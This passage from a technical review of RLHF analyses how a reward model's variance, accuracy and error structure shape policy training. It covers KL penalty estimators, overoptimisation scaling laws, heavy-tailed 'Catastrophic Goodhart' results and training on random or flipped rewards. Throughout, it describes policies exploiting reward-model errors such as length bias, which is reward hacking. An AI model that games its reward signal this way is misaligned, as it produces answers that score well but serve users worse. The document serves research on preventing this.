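Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open model. They relabelled the response pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset with a public reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on 80% of the training data and kept the remaining 8,284 prompts for RLHF with RLOO. The reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback.

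A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's own scores, but multiplied them by 0.001 on half the prompts. It still ranked every pair correctly, but the gaps between scores on those prompts almost disappeared.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
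| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The policy's ArmoRM score rose much more slowly under the compressed model than under less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised this score more than training directly on ArmoRM's scores did. With longer training, though, the score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall.

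The next table shows how well the properties of the six reward models correlated with the policy's improvement after one epoch.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in training reward | Correlation with the rise in ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
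| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations depend heavily on the compressed model, which has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance, so they don't mean that accuracy does harm. Among the five learned reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so comparing them can't show which matters more.

The link between variance and the intended outcome was also weaker in four replications with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. Variance still correlated with the rise in training reward at 0.66 to 0.94, but with the rise in the ground truth score at only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance therefore seems to be a good guide to how fast the training reward rises but a poor one to whether the answers improve.

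The variance figures depend partly on prompt offsets. To put the reward models on a common scale, Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts together. A variance of 0.256 for ArmoRM therefore means that about a quarter of the variation in its scores is between responses to the same prompt, and the rest is between prompts. But *Poolwise* shows that offsets can change this share to almost any value without changing any comparison within a prompt. In one of the replications, Razin and colleagues instead scaled every reward model to the same average variance within prompts. The variance calculated the original way still correlated at 0.94 with the rise in training reward, so something besides the overall size of the score gaps within prompts must also have mattered.

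Multiplying all the scores by a constant didn't change the pattern either. Razin and colleagues suggest that when the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise dominates the estimate, and scaling the scores amplifies that noise along with the gradient. Their optimiser, Adam, also divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so an overall change of scale should have little effect except relative to the KL penalty. The compressed model's weakness was specific to half of its prompts, which contributed almost nothing to training.

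GRPO would largely undo that compression because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Multiplying the scores by 0.001 shrinks their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with public reward models but not with the compressed one. Whether a low-variance reward model slows learning therefore depends on the training method. Small score gaps have little effect on the policy under RLOO, but under GRPO they can have as much effect as large ones, and so can any errors they contain.

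In all these results, ArmoRM's score stands for the intended outcome. "Perfectly accurate" means only that a reward model agrees with ArmoRM, so any bias ArmoRM has toward length or formatting counts as quality. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different reward model as the ground truth and found a similar pattern, but the second model could have the same biases.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

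Two reward models with the same accuracy and variance can make different mistakes. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues sort errors by whether they slow the rise in true reward, barely change it or speed it up.

Their analysis covers a single prompt with a finite set of possible responses, exact gradients and very small steps. It uses a simple softmax policy, in which each response's log-probability is a linear function of fixed features, apart from a shared constant. If learning about one response doesn't carry over to the others, the rule for each response is

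rate of change of its logit = its probability × its advantage

The logit is the number that the softmax turns into a probability.

Two kinds of error are mostly harmless under this rule. If a response's score is below the policy's average, its advantage is negative and it generally loses probability, so it matters little how far too low the score is. The exception is the best response, which training should make more likely. Errors on improbable responses also have little effect, because the rule multiplies the advantage by the probability. However, the probability below which an error is certain to be harmless shrinks exponentially with training time.

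An error can even be beneficial if it gives a low score to a mediocre response that the policy often produces. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible responses. The best had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05, and a mediocre one had a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5. Three bad ones, with rewards of −1, shared the rest. The average reward was therefore 0, and the logits of the two better responses began to rise at these rates:

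- best response: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- mediocre response: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

The mediocre response gains probability eight times as fast, which lowers the probability of the best one. Once the policy produces the mediocre response almost every time, the reward variance is close to zero and learning stalls.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward falls to −0.9, which raises the best response's advantage to 1.9 and its rate to 0.095. The mediocre response's rate is −0.05, so the policy moves straight towards the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

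This result depends on how the policy represents the responses. If the mediocre and best responses have similar features, making one more likely also makes the other more likely, so the mediocre response need not hinder learning the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, the policy may never learn to give the best response.

The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one. The analysis adds a less obvious error, giving a middling score to a bad response that the policy is more likely to produce than the best one. The policy can then stall on the bad response even though the reward model ranks the best response first.

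Shang and colleagues tested a related prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried the same two formatting or wording constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, while the other gave one point only if both were met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half points could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. With the stricter reward, the policy learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Partial credit can therefore keep a policy from learning the harder constraint, but without it the policy may rarely receive any reward to learn from.

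### How well the new measures predicted results

The theory suggests ignoring some ranking mistakes when evaluating a reward model. Harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the average of the policy's own responses, since training would make that response less likely anyway. Another version also gives more weight to responses the policy is likely to produce.

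Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train each of four policies on UltraFeedback prompts with RLOO, and again measured improvement with ArmoRM. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with improvement stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse guide than accuracy on the training prompts, and its correlations with improvement were negative.

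The small reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward is an example of what these measures can miss. It ranked 82.8% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, a figure that is the same for every policy because it isn't calculated from the policy's own responses.

| Policy | Harm-aware accuracy | Change in ArmoRM score | Rank among 13 reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.854 | +0.28 | 1st |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.892 | +0.22 | 13th |
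| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.832 | −0.97 | 13th |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.850 | −1.95 | 13th |

The best reward model for one policy therefore made two others much worse. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama-3.2-1B policy to its starting point in only 0.9% of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this, since it was almost the same for this policy as for OLMo. The reward model scored only 39.0 on RewardBench 2, but another that scored 30.6 improved all four policies.

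### One reward model, different policies

Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depends on the policy. They compared four public reward models on several starting policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had a reward variance of 0.56 on their own fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, but only 0.32 on Meta's instruction-tuned version, perhaps because the answers from Meta's version are more alike. Of the four, it improved Meta's version the most, but a different reward model worked best for their own version.

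RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance on every policy and rose the most during training, but measured by ArmoRM, it was never the best reward model to train on. It was also the least accurate of the four on the policies' own responses. Wide gaps between scores help the policy learn quickly, but what it learns depends on which responses score higher.

The strength of the link between reward and the intended outcome therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, so training can change it even if the reward model stays the same. When the leap-year policy gives each of the four possible answers equally often, the scores have a variance of 0.40, and correctness accounts for only a tenth of it. After enough training, the policy might fully exploit the bias towards length and write only long answers, half of them still wrong. The variance would then fall to 0.04, all of it due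 to correctness. The reward gap between a correct and a wrong answer of the same length would still be 0.4, but GRPO's normalisation would raise the difference in their advantages from 0.63 to 2.

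## What the KL penalty and prolonged optimisation do to the link

The KL penalty can weaken the link between behaviour and reward even when the reward model is error-free, because it adds a second reward for staying close to the reference policy. Long training can also weaken the link by moving the policy towards responses that the reward model scores less accurately.

### The penalty, token by token

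A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To compute the penalty, training code runs the finished response through the frozen reference policy as well and compares the two probabilities of each token:

penalty on a token = β · [log π(token) − log π_ref(token)]

Suppose β is 0.1 and the short leap-year answer opens with "No". If the reference policy gave that word a probability of 0.2 and training has raised it to 0.6, the penalty on the word is 0.1 × log(0.6/0.2) = 0.11. A later word whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 has a penalty of −0.02, and a word whose probability hasn't changed has a penalty of zero. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the penalties add up to β times the log-ratio for the whole response. One response can therefore have a negative penalty, but the average over the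 policy's own responses can't be negative. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over its tokens.

Correctness doesn't enter the formula. The word "No" would cost 0.11 even if 1900 had been a leap year. But the penalty isn't noise either, because it follows a fixed rule and averaging over more samples doesn't remove it. Written out, the total reward for a response is

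r(x, y) + β · log π_ref(y|x) − β · log π(y|x)

The middle term rewards responses that the reference policy often gives, including its usual mistakes. The last term rewards responses that the policy being trained rarely gives, so the total reward for any one response falls as the policy gives it more often. When training starts, the two policies are identical and these two terms cancel, so the penalty only matters once the policy has moved away from the reference.

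### Penalties that don't penalise

There are too many possible responses to average over, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimates. K1 is the log-ratio above. K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is the reference policy's probability of a token divided by the policy's own. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1. Both are correct on average, but what the policy learns depends on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the training loss and differentiates it. The table shows the results of training two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on maths problems.

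| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | No penalty on average, unstable training |
| K3 | Wrong gradient, training collapsed | Wrong gradient, stable training |

Differentiating K1 in the loss gives ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's responses for the same reason that a prompt offset cancels. Raising β in such a run therefore adds noise but no penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) likewise describes a "vanilla" estimate that enforces no KL regularisation.

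GRPO puts K3 in the loss. The average gradient for each token is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the intended divergence with the two policies swapped. This still pulls the policy towards the reference, but penalises deviations differently. When K3 is in the reward instead, the average gradient is that of the intended divergence minus that of the swapped one. These two gradients are almost equal near the reference policy, so they nearly cancel, which may explain why training collapsed.

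### The best policy under the penalty

If the penalty works as intended, the best possible policy has a simple formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, solve the formula for the score, which gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z, and put that into the training objective for one prompt:

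E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of this proof. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and his co-authors interpret the result as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

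For two responses A and B, Z cancels:

log-odds of A over B = old log-odds + [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / β

Suppose the reference policy gives a poor answer nine times as often as a good one, and the reward model correctly scores the good answer higher. If these are the only two answers, the best policy gives the good one this often:

| Reward gap | β | Share of good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 94% |
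| 0.25 | 0.1 | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 15% |

The reward gap has to reach β · log 9 just to make the two answers equally likely. That is 0.22 when β is 0.1 and 2.2 when β is 1.

The policy stops changing when the penalty offsets the reward gap. In the first row, the good answer has gone from 10% to 94%, so its penalty is 0.1 × log(0.94/0.1) = 0.22. Subtracting this from its score of 0.5 leaves a total reward of 0.28. The poor answer scores 0 but has become much rarer, so it receives a bonus of 0.28. Both answers now have the same total reward, so contingency measured on total reward has fallen to zero. The reward model still scores the good answer 0.5 higher, and the policy has learned to produce it more often than the poor one.

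### Weak rewards and strong penalties

The second and third rows of the table are equal because only the ratio of the gap to β matters. Halving the gap through label noise therefore has the same effect as doubling β. Under the Bradley-Terry model, randomly flipping about a quarter of the labels would halve a gap of 0.5. Someone who saw only the trained policy couldn't tell whether its developers had noisy labels or chose a high β.

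For a single pair of responses, randomly flipping preference labels is exactly equivalent to raising the KL penalty coefficient β. Across many pairs, the equivalent β varies, because flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. Noise therefore weakens the correction of the reference policy's worst mistakes the most. Flipping 20% of the labels has the same effect as multiplying β by 1.7 when the true preference is 60%, but by 3.4 when it is 99%.

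GRPO partly avoids this because it divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which cancels any halving of all the gaps between them. But this also makes the KL penalty relatively weakest where the scores are nearly equal. In the earlier group whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.007, the division multiplies the reward by about 140 while β stays the same.

GRPO's swapped divergence also changes the optimum. If the good and poor answers were single tokens and the scores were not normalised, a score gap of 0.5 would give the good answer a probability of 82% instead of 94% at β = 0.1, and 17% instead of 15% at β = 1.

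### How over-optimisation develops

These calculations assume that the reward model's gap stays right however far the policy moves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so their standard of quality was a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies.

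They used two methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d · (A − B·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (A − B·log d)

A and B are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues first fitted the best-of-n curve to values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Between those two values of n, the KL divergence rises from about 6 to 10 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

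The slope of each curve is the quality gained from a little more optimisation. For best-of-n it is A − 2B·d, so it falls steadily, reaches zero at the peak and then turns negative. The whole gain is lost once the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly and loses its gain at 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Although the reward model stays the same throughout, a higher score goes with better answers before the peak, makes no difference at the peak, and goes with worse answers after it.

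Larger proxies had a smaller B, so their policies lost less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

### Why random error can't explain the decline

Gao and colleagues also worked out what purely random error would do. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, then each extra point of score brings on average this much quality:

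variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The share of the apparent gain that is real would equal the squared correlation between score and quality. By the earlier conversion, this is about 0.23 for a reward model with a ranking accuracy of 0.66. About three quarters of the apparent gain would not be real, but the rest would be real at every score, so quality would keep rising with the score.

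Another kind of error must therefore cause the observed peak. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as much longer answers.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels can correct some of this. If developers retrain it k times at equal distances along the way, the fitted curve implies an extra gain of B·d·log k, provided A and B stay constant between rounds. Four rounds would add 1.39·B·d. Retraining doesn't recover the gain lost to random error.

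Like ArmoRM in the earlier experiments, the gold model may have its own biases. Gao and colleagues also note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people actually want.

### The penalty as early stopping

In most of these experiments, Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the size of the penalty. A penalised policy followed the same curve and stopped sooner. At any given divergence it had a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

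*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes from this result that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. But Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the divergence, and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why.

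### Later tests of the curves

The reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4-judged win rates and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, so these data don't single out the logarithmic form. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality.

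Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given number of labels. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in quality can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because picking the best of N random draws gains at most about σ · √(2 · log N) and costs about log N in divergence. The second applies because the labels carry information only about the responses that appear in them.

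More labels raise this ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The best divergence budget grows like the logarithm of the number of labels, M, so doubling the labels adds about 0.7 nats to it.

The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, was then applied to 128 new prompts. The peak gain grew in line with the square root of log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy). Log M itself fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and the difference wasn't significant for that proxy. The data clearly reject growth in proportion to M or its square root.

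In some runs, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The curve kept the same general shape, with a slightly looser fit of 0.947 to 0.963. Their theory gives the same rate of growth with and without such noise, but they suggest that noisy labels mean more comparisons are needed before the pattern becomes clear.

They used best-of-N and also reweighted sampled responses by exp(score/β), which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which they name as a next step. Their work therefore updates the evidence on labels and divergence but doesn't retest Gao and colleagues' finding about the penalty.

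*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applied six leading reward models to a dataset of maths, formal proof and code problems, with 10,000 responses per problem. Correct responses had higher average scores, but for most of the reward models, the scores of wrong responses often varied more. In such cases, best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses, improves up to some value of N and then gets worse. The turning point predicted by the paper's theory matched the observed one.

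If a reward model's errors are larger for wrong answers than for right ones, that alone can reverse the link between score and correctness at high scores, even when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose half the responses are correct, and their scores are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while scores for wrong responses are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Given one correct and one wrong response, the reward model then scores the correct one higher 71% of the time. About 66% of responses that score above 1 are correct, but this falls to 50% above 3 and 7% above 5.

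### When the error has heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true utility plus an error and ask how often the error takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. A normal distribution is light-tailed. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

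Their first theorem states that if reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an expected reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but gives responses with enormous rewards slightly more often.

Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability that reward exceeds t is 1/t³, for t above 1. Reward then exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that exceeds 1,000 in 0.5% of responses raises the expected reward by about 7.5, at a KL divergence of only 0.07 nats from the reference policy. If it instead exceeds 100,000 in 0.005% of responses, the gain is the same but the divergence falls to 0.001 nats. If rewards followed a standard normal distribution, exceeding 1,000 in 0.5% of responses would require a divergence of about 2,500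 nats.

The sum Z in the formula for the best policy becomes infinite, so no best policy exists. If true utility is light-tailed, it stays close to its starting value when the divergence is close to zero, so the policy can earn unlimited reward with almost no improvement in true utility.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light tails. If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the utility of the best policy without limit.

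### Measured tails

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but they matter less because no sensible reference policy generates random tokens.

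They also searched for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. The best one scored 2.24, while Llama's own texts averaged 0.33. Llama would almost never produce this sequence, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a large divergence, 13.35 nats, and gain only about 0.02 in expected reward.

Newer evidence is consistent with this. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores a Skywork-Reward-V2 model gave to partial solutions to competition maths problems. The full distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve in all nine additional examples.

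These measurements describe the scores, not the errors, although it would be unusual for a light-tailed score to contain a heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues also searched only a tiny part of the possible texts, and they think rewards based on real-world outcomes, such as trading profits, could well have heavy tails.

If light-tailed error were independent of utility, the decline that Gao and colleagues saw should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the two are probably dependent, because responses with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of utility but occurs only for mediocre responses. Selecting for high reward then picks out mediocre responses, and the gain in utility disappears.

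### Replies to the heavy-tail result

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar conclusion about tails and separated two outcomes: optimising the measure can become useless for the true goal, or it can become harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption of independence. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If goal and error are jointly normal, the average value of the goal among responses that score above a high threshold m is roughly

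m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for a goal that varies more than the error, and conclude that the goal keeps rising. A weaker condition seems to be enough, because the formula's numerator is the covariance between goal and score, which is positive for any reward model that ranks better than chance. But the correlation between goal and score among the selected responses falls towards zero. Optimisation against a reward model can therefore still help even when the model is almost useless for ranking the very best responses against each other.

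In one example with heavy-tailed error, large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, faster when the tail is lighter. The example was constructed by hand, so it doesn't show what usually happens, but it does show that the relationship between the error and the goal can matter more than how heavy the tail is.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a penalty based on Rényi divergence in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π_ref, which grows slowly even when the ratio is huge, whereas Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 10 for the policy that exceeds 1,000 and about 15 for the one that exceeds 100,000. KL divergence fell between these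 two policies, but Rényi divergence rises, so the penalty is larger for the more extreme exploit.

A fixed limit on Rényi divergence provably keeps the expected reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions. In experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. But these experiments used either deliberately heavy-tailed rewards or tokens chosen to attack the reward model, so the results don't show that ordinary RLHF needs to replace the KL penalty.

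The catastrophic policy is also hard to reach in practice, because training can reinforce only responses that the policy samples. At 4,096 responses per step, the number NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super, a one-in-a-billion response would appear about once every 244,000 steps. A policy could still reach such a response gradually if milder versions of it also earned extra reward. For current reward models, dependence between error and quality seems a more likely cause of over-optimisation than heavy tails.

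### What the penalty costs and what it protects

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 cut the share of good answers from 94% to 15% in the earlier example, but it also limits the harm when the reward model prefers the wrong answer. Suppose the reference policy gives the short, correct leap-year answer nine times as often as the long, wrong one, and the reward model scores the long one 0.8 higher. The optimal policy then gives the wrong answer 99.7% of the time with β at 0.1, but only 20% of the time with β at 1.

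Dividing every gap by β doesn't change the shares of the reward that come from correctness and length. The case for the penalty is that length's share grows as the policy moves away from the responses that labellers judged. The curves of Gao and colleagues support this, as does the finding by Aouad and colleagues that the best divergence budget depends on the number of labels. A moderate penalty therefore weakens the link to the intended outcome near the reference policy, but prevents the larger loss caused by moving too far from it.

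This protection depends on which responses the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the policy's own responses, so the proxies were most accurate near the starting point. A public reward model trained on other models' responses may not be especially accurate there, in which case staying close to the reference policy gives less protection.

Shah and colleagues found that the KL penalty can also steady training when the samples come from an older version of the policy, and that correctly implemented penalties led to better results even on science questions outside the maths training. They used rewards from an answer checker, so these benefits have little to do with errors in a learned reward model.

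### How current recipes set the penalty

Training recipes in research papers from 2026 range from a clear KL penalty to none. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *iGRPO* (2026) found that a penalty brought only marginal gains on reasoning tasks and recommends setting the coefficient to zero for simplicity. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that the penalty had no noticeable effect on training.

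In other experiments, the penalty had a large effect. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without it, GRPO's errors increased during training when reward came only at the end of a task. That penalty tied the policy to the version that had generated the latest samples, not to a fixed reference, so it limited how fast the policy changed, not how far it could move in total. In *Where to Look* (2026), a stronger penalty reduced the harm from GRPO but did not prevent it. Training lowered a model's success rate at navigating to a given viewpoint from 24.8% to 15.0% with a coefficient of 0.05, and to 9.4% with 0.01.

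Developers can also restrict the policy by training only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) tried KL coefficients from 0 to 0.05 on machine translation. It concluded that the adapter already kept the policy from drifting, and that the reward's inability to distinguish between good translations limited quality.

The effect of a KL coefficient depends on the size of the reward gaps. If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a coefficient of 0.05 still lets the best policy multiply the odds of a right answer by about 485 million, and 0.001 allows a far larger increase. Penalties this small can slow the policy's change but barely limit how far it can eventually move, so it isn't surprising that removing them often changes nothing.

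Most of the experiments that found no need for a KL penalty used rewards that a program can check. Z.ai's decision to drop the penalty from GLM-5's reasoning stage fits this pattern. A sound checker stays accurate however far the policy moves, so the penalty is less needed. A learned reward model may not stay accurate, so these results are weak grounds for dropping the penalty when training with one.

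## What happens when reward is made random or wrong on purpose

The most direct way to test how strong a link between behaviour and reward training needs is to remove the link and see what the policy still learns. Most researchers who have tried this used maths problems that a program can check, because they can then set the error rate exactly. Learned reward models make different mistakes, which often correlate with features such as length. But a policy-gradient method turns rewards into updates in the same way wherever they come from. The experiments can therefore show how training on an uninformative reward changes a policy, but not how uninformative a learned reward model is.

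### Random rewards and wrong labels

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Shao and colleagues report these gains for different rewards:

| What earned the reward | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
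| A wrong answer stored as the label | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (reward assigned at random) | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

A random reward has a ΔP of zero, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Random rewards often produced no gain in two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

Some of the gain may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the score the untrained model gets with a few worked examples in its prompt.

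### Flipping the checker's verdicts

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used an accurate checker but reversed its verdicts on a random share of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, on 57,000 maths problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. With verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, the average ΔP is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reversals. At 50%, where the average ΔP is zero, training collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B did worse even without noise and tolerated less of it.

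The starting score of 5% makes the gain look larger than it probably was. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 40.8% on the same benchmark for what appears to be the same untrained model. Lv and colleagues' checker read only answers in a marked box, so much of the early gain may have come from the model learning to put its answers there.

Lv and colleagues suggest that noise did little harm because responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the use of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. The phrases were a surface feature that correlated with better answers only until the policy overused them.

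### How random reward can change behaviour

Random reward gives every response an expected advantage of zero, so its updates should cancel on average, but they don't cancel exactly in a small sample. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, these sampling errors make the policy drift at random, as gene frequencies do in a small population, and the drift shrinks as groups get larger. Drift alone can't explain a steady gain, because it would raise a behaviour in some runs and lower it in others.

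Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. PPO and GRPO ignore an update that would push a token's probability further outside a fixed range, often 0.8 to 1.2 times its value when the policy produced the sample. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper limit is above one, so clipping never blocks an upward push. But it does block further downward pushes once the probability has fallen below 0.72. Random rewards push both ways equally often, so the token gains on balance. A token that starts at 0.1 has no such advantage, because clipping also blocks upward pushes once its probability passes 0.12.

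Clipping has an effect only when the training code makes several updates from one batch, since the old and new probabilities are identical until the first update. Group normalisation also contributes by making the advantages from random rewards as large as those from informative ones.

The effect on accuracy depends on what the policy already tends to do. Concentrating on its most likely answer lowers accuracy if that answer is wrong and raises it if that answer is right, even when the policy gives the right answer only 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many different wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to work through problems by writing code, without running it. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards raised the share of responses that did this from 65% to over 90%. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* notes that this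 share also rose and fell with accuracy during training.

Making a model more confident doesn't always improve its performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing entropy, which measures how varied a policy's outputs are. It reports that clipping lowers entropy under spurious rewards, but that minimising entropy alone isn't enough to improve performance. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of minimising entropy depends on the task. Training Qwen2.5-7B only to lower its entropy raised its MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 70.8%, almost as much as correct rewards did, but lowered its score on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, from 45.2% to 37.5%.

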